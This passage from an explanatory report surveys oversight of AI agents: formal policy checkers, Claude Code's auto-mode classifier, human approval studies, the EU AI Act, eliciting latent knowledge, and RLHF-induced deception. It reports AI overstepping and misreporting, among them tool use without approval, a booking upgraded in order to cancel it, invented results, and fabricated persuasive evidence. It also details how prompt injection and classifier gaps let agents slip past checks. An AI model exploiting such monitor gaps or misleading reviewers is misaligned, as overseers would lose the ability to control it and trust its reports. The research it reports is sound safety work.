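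Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with a language model that reads the record and gives a verdict. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, and both judged runs by seven agent models. On average across the seven, FormalJudge raised accuracy from 60 to 76 percent on a benchmark of unsafe behaviour, from 66 to 75 percent on everyday tasks with many constraints, and from 65 to 94 percent on agents that may invent results when they can't complete a task. In the last setting, even a judging model with 7 billion parameters judged agents ten times its size correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

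"Accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of three language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, that voted on each run. No person labelled the runs, so a mistake that the panel tends to make would count as the right answer. By this standard, FormalJudge was wrong about a quarter of the time on two of the three benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues trace most of its errors to its language model, which either broke the request into the wrong conditions or misread a fact in the record.

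FormalJudge's verdicts can also help an agent correct itself. When Claude Opus 4.5 was shown which conditions it had violated and tried again, its safety score rose from 70.7 to 99.8 percent over three rounds. A small Qwen model improved less, from 30.8 to 49.4 percent.

### Allowing only the tools the task needs

A policy can also be a set of rules about single tool calls, which is simpler than a formula about a whole plan. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule specifies a tool and the arguments it may receive. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

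Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize the user's recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post messages. After the agent looks up the account name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that account. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the agent tries to follow it, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email.

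A language model writes these policies and updates them during the run, so planted text might persuade it to add the missing permission. To prevent this, a solver compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, Progent accepts the update automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other update needs approval, so the set of permitted actions can shrink automatically but cannot grow without approval. Gallo's rule for delegation chains works the same way, but it applies to hand-overs between agents, while Progent's applies over time within one agent's work.

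On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. But in these tests, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show that a language model can write good narrow policies, but provide little evidence about the guarantee, which depends on somebody refusing bad expansions. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of the updates there were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to read.

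*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write by hand. A language model that writes them still has to work out what the user meant. Given Yeh's request to find open dinner reservations, it would have to decide whether to allow the booking tool, which his assistant got wrong. Some manipulation also stays within any sensible policy. If a seller's web page tricks a shopping agent into preferring one of several products the user would accept, the policy would still allow the purchase.

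### Keeping planted text away from the planner

Progent lets the agent read planted instructions but limits the actions it can take in response. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps such instructions away from the model that makes the plan. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, one language model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and can only return values such as an address or a summary. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

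CaMeL guarantees that text from an email or a web page can't add a step to the plan. That text can still change a value, such as the address to which the agent sends a file, or determine which planned branch the program takes. The policies are meant to catch harmful values, for example by blocking the agent from sending private data to someone who isn't entitled to read it.

This design also helps a reviewer with two of the four claims behind a plan. The interpreter runs the same program that she reads and that CaMeLoT checks, so the stated plan is the real plan and the agent can't depart from it. She still has to establish that the plan's assumptions are true and that its steps are authorised.

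The drawback is that the planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo tasks as comparable to an unprotected agent's. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured a larger drop in performance on 112 professional tasks that an orchestrator shares among four sub-agents. When every agent used CaMeL, the completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

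They also found that the guarantee for a single agent doesn't extend to a group of agents. In their demonstration, an orchestrator asks one agent for information from a database, then includes a summary of it in an instruction to a second agent. The second agent treats the entire message as its user's request, including anything an attacker planted in the database. This repeats the mistake of recording the orchestrator's words as the user's. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

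On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels. The extra protection lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on the professional benchmark. These tests used no policies about data, so they measure only the protection of the plan's steps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists further gaps, including CaMeL's trust in the user's initial prompt, which may contain text pasted from elsewhere.

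### Where the policy comes from

In Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, the main question is how much say users have over the policy. The survey distinguishes several ways to get from what a user wants to the rules that software applies. For Yue's inbox, they might look like this:

| How the policy is made | What happens | What can go wrong |
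|---|---|---|
| A model predicts it | The model infers from "suggest what to delete" that the agent only needs to read mail | It infers too much or too little, and Yue may never see the result |
| A model translates it | Yue writes "never delete anything without my approval" and the model turns this into a rule | The rule covers deleting but not archiving |
| A fixed procedure translates it | Yue chooses "ask every time" from a menu | The menu has no option for what she wants |
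| The user writes it | Yue writes the rule in the policy language herself | She has to learn the language and may make mistakes |

Michael and Roesner looked for systems that require little work from users, express policies formally, and enforce them without relying on a language model's judgement. Many of the 21 systems they reviewed meet one or two of these criteria, but none meets all three. None has a proof that its enforcement software is correct, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

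The commercial agents tested in May and June 2026 mostly either asked the user constantly or left the decision to a language model. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval for every action that a permission covered, while its agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot sometimes used a tool without asking, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval". It created an email draft this way and, when asked why, said it had inferred permission from the prompt. A user who picks that setting would reasonably expect to approve every use of the tool.

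### A language model as the checker

Nobody can write a formula for every command a programmer might want to run, so Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, uses a language model to apply rules written in ordinary language. It is now the default on most plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested.

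Most actions don't go to the classifier. Auto mode allows tools that only read or search, as well as edits to files inside the project, because the programmer can review and undo those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier, which has more than twenty default rules for blocking things like destroying data, disabling logs and using credentials that the agent happened to find. The classifier evaluates what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script.

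The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and also the results that tools return, because planted instructions come from those results. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier judged overreaching actions less accurately. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that the user had plainly asked for.

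Without tool results, the classifier can't always trace where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up.

The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, with instructions to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reads the same material and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured the error rates on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

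| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. So although the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, the classifier's own reasoning sometimes leads to one. With only 52 cases of overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

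In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had misjudged consent, for example by treating approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but every version it tried did more harm than good. That isn't surprising, since courts have to decide case by case how far an instruction to a human agent extends.

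When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, with an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt instead of ending the job.

### Effects and rules that nobody wrote down

A checker can only account for effects that somebody has described to it. Soteria relies on a *contract* for each tool that specifies what the tool needs and does. The monitor aborts the run if a result contradicts the contract, but it can't detect an effect that the contract leaves out. For example, cancelling a flight might also cancel the customer's airport transfer. If the contract mentioned only the flight, Soteria would verify the plan even though it left the customer without a transfer.

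Other effects occur outside the actions the checker inspects. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its outside tools. This avoids changing the agent, but Progent then can't check calls to the agent's built-in tools. Auto mode's exception for project files has a similar weakness, because edits to those files skip the classifier. An edit to a script may be harmless until another system runs the script that night.

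A missing rule is harder to find than a missing effect, because the plan may pass every check. In one airline task that He and colleagues describe, a customer wants to cancel two reservations. An agent without a guard upgraded one of them to business class and then cancelled it, since the airline allows business-class bookings to be cancelled. The researchers call this an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit, although the benchmark gave the agent full marks.

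Soteria would have stopped that run because the agent had also skipped the check for flown flights. But none of Soteria's formulas about cancelling or changing a reservation forbids an upgrade made in order to cancel. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again, confirmed that no flight had been flown and then cancelled would apparently satisfy all of them. The airline might regard this as cheating or as a service the customer has paid for. It would have to decide and add a formula if necessary, and would probably think of the question only after an agent had upgraded a booking in order to cancel it.

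## What people catch when they approve actions and plans

If an airline hasn't decided whether its agent may upgrade a booking to cancel it, the airline could have the agent ask an employee each time. Agent products often handle gaps in their rules by showing a person an action or a plan and waiting for approval. This protects people only if the reviewer rejects the actions and plans that she should reject.

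### One command at a time

When Claude Code is not in auto mode, it asks the user to approve many commands before it runs them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents.

Anthropic thinks the first figure suggests that many people click through by reflex. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are routine and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The higher rejection rate for plans also doesn't establish that people read plans more carefully, because a plan has many steps and one bad step is reason enough to reject it. If users objected to 3 percent of steps, whether shown alone or in a plan, they would reject about 39 percent of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39).

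Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy them. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 62 percent had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic planted something for them to catch. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands. The published totals imply these results:

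| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers caught 13.6 percent and the classifier caught 89 percent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone.

Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. The testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster all along.

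The company was testing its own product and published the results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A programmer would probably look more carefully at a command that deletes her own database, and she would know better whether her work called for it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

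The planted commands were also easier for the classifier to catch because they were plainly dangerous. It missed a larger share of the real cases of overreach, mostly because it misjudged what the user had consented to. Users have an advantage there because they know what they asked for. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those cases users would have caught, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

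### Rules that put the decision off

If people approve too much when a prompt interrupts them, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which the day's tasks required 11. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

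There were three groups:

- The first group approved or refused every action.
- The second group decided only on actions that a language model had passed on to them, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- The third group began by writing four rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, for sending or publishing information, for deleting something and for access to private information. Actions under an "ask" rule then came up as prompts.

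The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 39.6 percent compared with 59.6 percent in the first group. The adjusted gap was 20.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The second group blocked 53.9 percent, but its lead over the rule writers was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the rules settled nothing in advance. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to the participants for a decision, and they approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

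The "ask" rules can't be the whole explanation, because the first group had to decide about everything and still blocked more. The rule writers approved 66.8 percent of the overreach they were asked about, while the first group approved 40.3 percent. Some of that difference could arise because people who had written "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, which left those prompts to people who minded less. But this would not lower the total that the group blocked, since the total includes what the "never" rules stopped. Actions that ran under "allow" rules account for at most 6 points of the 20-point gap in total overreach blocked, so the rest has to come from the rule writers saying yes more often when asked.

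Yan's data don't show why they did. Perhaps someone who has chosen "ask" sees the prompt as proof that her rule is working, and relaxes. Fatigue is a poor explanation, because the rule writers saw fewer prompts than the first group, an average of 10.9 compared with 18. Differences between the people in each group might explain it, since Yan put all the late recruits into the rules group. However, the gap was 25 points among the people who joined while assignment was random.

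The approvals may not all have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. The participants were the assistant's principals as well as its reviewers, so by approving the call they may have authorized it. Yan therefore also compared the outcomes with what participants had said beforehand about the same actions. The rule writers stopped less overreach than the group whose prompts the model had screened, and their outcomes were no closer to what they had said they wanted.

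Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, because participants had no way of knowing that no useful action would need their private data. Both actions that used private information in this simulated day were overreach, so "never", which only 10 of 35 participants chose, would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Yan suggests letting the system propose narrower rules based on a user's repeated choices. For example, after a user approves several messages to one person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else.

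People in Yan's first group caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, despite spending only about eight seconds on each decision. They read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands, and more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. If bad actions are hard to catch partly because they are rare, reviewers will do worst with agents that seldom make mistakes.

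Participants in all three of Yan's groups felt they had a lot of control, so asking users whether they feel in control of an agent isn't a good test of whether they are.

### Reviewing a whole plan

Approving a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one large one, made before the agent has done anything, which in principle gives the reviewer time to think. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) first asked ten software practitioners what they do with plans. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result later or could undo it. One would read at most a page before accepting, and reported that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes. Another said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press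 "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool that gives coding agents' plans a fixed structure. Each plan shows

- what the agent inspected and what it could not reach
- the assumptions it relies on, each with its support, which may be a file in the project, an outside source, a test still to come or nothing at all
- unusual decisions, with the reason and the alternatives the agent rejected
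- the checks that will determine whether each phase is complete, including any that need a person's judgement.

Instructions that only the agent needs are collapsed. The reviewer can comment on any part, edit the text or reject an assumption. Any assumption she doesn't reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this default because a button for every assumption could have become one more thing to click through.

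They tried Waypoint with 16 developers, each of whom planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them had worked on. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. They reviewed each plan until they thought an agent could carry it out alone. One asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in a trash folder for 30 days, with the remaining time on display. Felder and colleagues counted every such request, along with questions and endorsements:

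| What the reviewer addressed | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software must do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Questions and requests for more detail | 25 | 14 |
| How the plan is presented | 7 | 12 |
| Managing the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Endorsement of something in the plan | 8 | 0 |

With Waypoint, developers made many more requests about the software's behaviour and how to verify it, and fewer about the plan's layout. They spent more of their attention on making the plan readable when they had an ordinary one. Even so, developers made no comments in 7 of the 32 sessions.

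The extra scrutiny took time. Waypoint plans took an average of 18.0 minutes from first draft to acceptance, compared with 8.2 minutes for ordinary plans, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Reviewers sent plans back 21 times with each tool, so the extra time didn't come from more rounds of revision.

Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes, rating this 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38. But their scores on a short quiz did not differ significantly between the tools, and neither did their ratings of how well they understood what the plan would change and why. When asked afterwards to choose between the tools, 15 of the 16 developers said Waypoint had given them the better understanding.

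The quiz isn't strong evidence that a tidy format has the worrying effect of making people readier to approve a plan they understand no better. It had three questions, two of them about how the existing software works, and with 16 people it could easily have missed a modest difference in understanding. Felder and colleagues argue that a reviewer doesn't need to know the whole codebase as long as she can judge the plan's scope, assumptions and evidence. A developer who has just corrected a plan also has good reason to trust it more.

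A bigger limitation is that the researchers planted no errors in the plans. They measured how much reviewers asked for, not how many errors reviewers would find. If an agent labels a guess as something it found in the project's files, Waypoint would display the guess as well supported, and a busy reviewer might skip it. Repeating the study with a few false assumptions in each plan would show whether the labels help people catch errors or just lead them to skip whatever is marked as well supported.

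### Plans that look right

An earlier experiment did include flawed plans, although the model behind them, GPT-3.5-turbo, is now very old. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. The agent's plans were correct for three of the tasks and faulty for the other three.

About half of the participants could not edit the plans. They read each one and said whether they trusted it to produce the right outcome. Averaged over the tasks, about 87 percent trusted the plans, whether the plans were correct or flawed.

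In the task with the clearest fault, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both trades into one step. The tutorial had explained that the agent performs only one action per step, so a reviewer who remembered this could have predicted that the agent would skip a trade. Unless the plan was edited, the agent never completed the task correctly. Between 80 and 89 percent of the people who saw this plan trusted it.

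A flawed plan could still lead to the right result, so trusting one was not always a mistake. The researchers also marked down a plan for paying off a credit card, but the agent got the correct result 78 percent of the time when it carried out that plan alone.

The remaining participants could edit the plans, which improved the currency plan a little, raising the share of correct outcomes from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But editing lowered the average quality of all three plans that were already correct. On the alarm task, when the agent worked alone after the planning stage, correct outcomes fell from 95 to 75 percent. Editing a plan doesn't help much if the reviewer can't tell which parts need changing. Taking part in the planning also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

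Today's models write far better plans, so we can infer little from the experiment about how many flawed plans people now accept. It is still a useful warning about relying on a general impression of a plan. The faults in a modern agent's plans are presumably rarer and subtler, so they would be harder to spot by reading alone.

### When an explanation helps

People *over-rely* on an AI system when they go along with it even though it is wrong. Explanations often don't prevent this by exposing bad reasoning. In research summarized by Felder and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations make people accept an AI system's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations are correct (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021). The summary also cites a more encouraging finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues, that people over-rely less when engaging with the AI's answer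 takes less effort (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023).

These results are compatible if an explanation can make an answer more acceptable without making it easier to check. Suppose an agent proposes deleting 300 newsletters because Yue no longer reads them. The reason sounds sensible, but she would have to look up 300 senders to check it. If the agent instead lists the date she last opened something from each sender, she can sort the list and see within a minute whether any date is recent.

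Each Waypoint assumption based on the project's files also links to the relevant file, so a developer can check it with one click. Felder and colleagues cite evidence that showing people an AI system's sources can bring their trust closer to what its accuracy warrants.

An easy check helps only if it covers a fact that matters to the decision. Yue can confirm from the list of dates that she hasn't opened a newsletter since March, but that doesn't settle whether she wants to keep it. An agent, or someone who has hijacked it, can also choose which facts are easy to check. In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that Google DeepMind expects attacks meant to exhaust reviewers with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

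### How often to ask

Every check takes time, but so does fixing an error found late. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice of when to check as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people supervise agents and saw much the same sequence in most of the 40 runs. The person compares the outcome with what they wanted. If something is wrong, they go through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while the agent redoes everything from there.

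Suppose she has verified the work up to step i, and her next check comes after step j. A check takes time c, inspecting one step in search of an error takes d, and redoing one step takes the agent r. The time she can still expect to spend on checks and repairs is

T(i, j) = c + P · V(j) + Σₘ Qₘ · [(m − i) · d + (j − m + 1) · r + V(m − 1)].

Here P is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct, and Qₘ is the probability that the first error among them is at step m. V(k) is the lowest expected time from step k onward, assuming she makes all later checks at the best moments. It is zero once she has verified the last step. The formula leaves out the time to explain a correction, because she has to explain each one no matter when she finds the error.

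Take a task with two steps, each correct 90 percent of the time, and let c, d and r all be one minute. Once she has verified the first step, the remaining time is V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), which gives 1.33 minutes. If she checks only at the end, the time for the whole task is

V(0) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + V(0)) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33),

or about 1.9 minutes. Checking after each step would take 2.7 minutes, so she should wait. If each step were correct only half the time, checking at the end would take 8.5 minutes and checking after each step 8.0, so the early check would just pay off. A larger r also favours early checks, since an unnoticed error then wastes more of the agent's work.

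The researchers tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on shopping, photo editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the schedule and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the schedule. It cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early in the task and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when the error came late.

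The model assumes that a person who checks a step always gets it right. Once she approves step 4, steps 1 to 4 are treated as correct and the search for errors covers only later steps. The evidence from Anthropic and Yan casts doubt on this assumption, and even in the researchers' own preliminary study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 runs. If reviewers miss errors, an extra check is less useful than the formula implies. The check can even do harm, because a wrongly approved step is left out of the later search.

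The model also measures cost only in time. Redoing a step can fix a mistake in a shopping cart, but it could not have reversed a permanent deletion by Yue's agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs, such as money and risk, and requiring checks for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

Under the formula, a more accurate agent needs fewer checks. Reviewers would then be interrupted less often and might give each check more attention, but they would also get less practice at finding errors. Experienced users may already be moving toward fewer checks. Bengio and colleagues cite data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let more actions run automatically than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. Counting only approvals would miss those interruptions.

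### What Article 14 expects of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

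This requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment published nine days earlier. According to the National Law Review, the new date for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement is 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that date for the part of the Act that contains Article 14. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028.

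Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category for agents, so an agent's classification depends on its use. The paper classes an agent that screens and ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not an agent that writes code. Article 14 would therefore usually not protect programmers who approve Claude's commands, or someone whose agent sorts her private mail.

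Where the article does apply, it addresses the right problem but leaves open how a provider can show that oversight works. It sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A provider might cite a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button as evidence. Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command by pressing a button, but 86 percent of them approved it. Knowing they were being evaluated didn't make them careful enough, so a warning may not help much either.

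Technical standards could be more specific about this. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 will have to address the gap in oversight when a system takes many steps on its own. In early 2026 the relevant standard was still a confidential draft, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

The experiments suggest a test that a standard could require. A company whose agent ranks job applicants could add a few strong candidates to the list the agent recommends rejecting, then count how many of them the recruiter decides not to reject. It should run the test late in the day as well as early in the morning, with only a few planted cases among many ordinary ones, because reviewers are most likely to miss mistakes late in the day and when there are few to find.

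## When a plan is too complex for its reviewer

Looking closely at a plan helps less when the agent has information that its reviewer lacks. Suppose an agent proposes 4,000 changes to a company's network settings and explains that they will keep intruders out. The engineer reviewing them could spend a week on the list and still not know whether change 2,817 gives someone a new way in. She can ask the agent, but she can't tell whether its answer is right. This problem can start in training, because developers train models partly on people's judgements, and people sometimes reward a wrong answer that convinces them.

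### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted video, and the system chooses actions whose video looks good to them. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video.

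Some of those sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have accounted for the tampering. This is its *latent knowledge*, information that the system has but doesn't show people. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an extra part that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

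The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

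| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer people would mark as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A perfect fake replaces it | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Training on the first two cases can't distinguish between the reporters, because they give the same answers and get the same score. Adding the third case would make things worse, since people would mark the honest answer as a mistake.

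The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a possible fix: rewarding a reporter whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A plain human simulator would score badly because it ignores most of that state. But a reporter could get around this by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that fit what a person can see. Its answers would then vary without becoming more honest.

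This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, and they say only that the method doesn't guarantee it. An agent's claims about its authority have the same problem. If developers reward the claims that reviewers accept, an agent could learn to report either what it is allowed to do or what a reviewer would believe it is allowed to do, and these reports would differ only where the reviewer can't check.

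### Did training on approval make errors more convincing?

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model better at its task or just better at seeming right.

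Wen and colleagues used two small language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one based on ratings of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The other language model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their human evaluators also tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

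Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the arguments. They could see the passage and had three minutes per argument. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
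|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward for arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were hardly more often correct, but the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the untrained model's program, yet the evaluator's tests found errors only in the untrained model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

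The reading result looks much weaker after a later check. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) examined the code and found that it cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training, about a tenth of their average length. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and the reward model received no passage.

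They reproduced the original pattern: the predicted rating rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model showed no sign of exploiting the reward model. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the exploitation didn't return. So the original effect depended on details of the set-up.

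Chandna and his co-authors tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people, so nobody has shown how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors would be. The programming result has a milder version of the same flaw. The code used in the experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs. The original paper doesn't mention the cuts, but Wen's team told Chandna's team that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators don't have all the facts either.

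The study is poor evidence about ordinary training. It is more useful for showing what happens when the model can't find the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it anyway, so the model can earn approval only by sounding right. An engineer reviewing 4,000 network changes is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the passage. Her agent may know the answer, which the reading model usually could not, but her approval will reward honesty only to the extent that she can distinguish it from dishonesty.

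### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

One remedy is to train the model to write output that a less capable checker can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this remedy, rewarding it only for correct answers to school maths problems. It got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people given 45 seconds to check a solution made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those of a less trained model.

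Their alternative is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the *helpful* role, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the *sneaky* role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that do.
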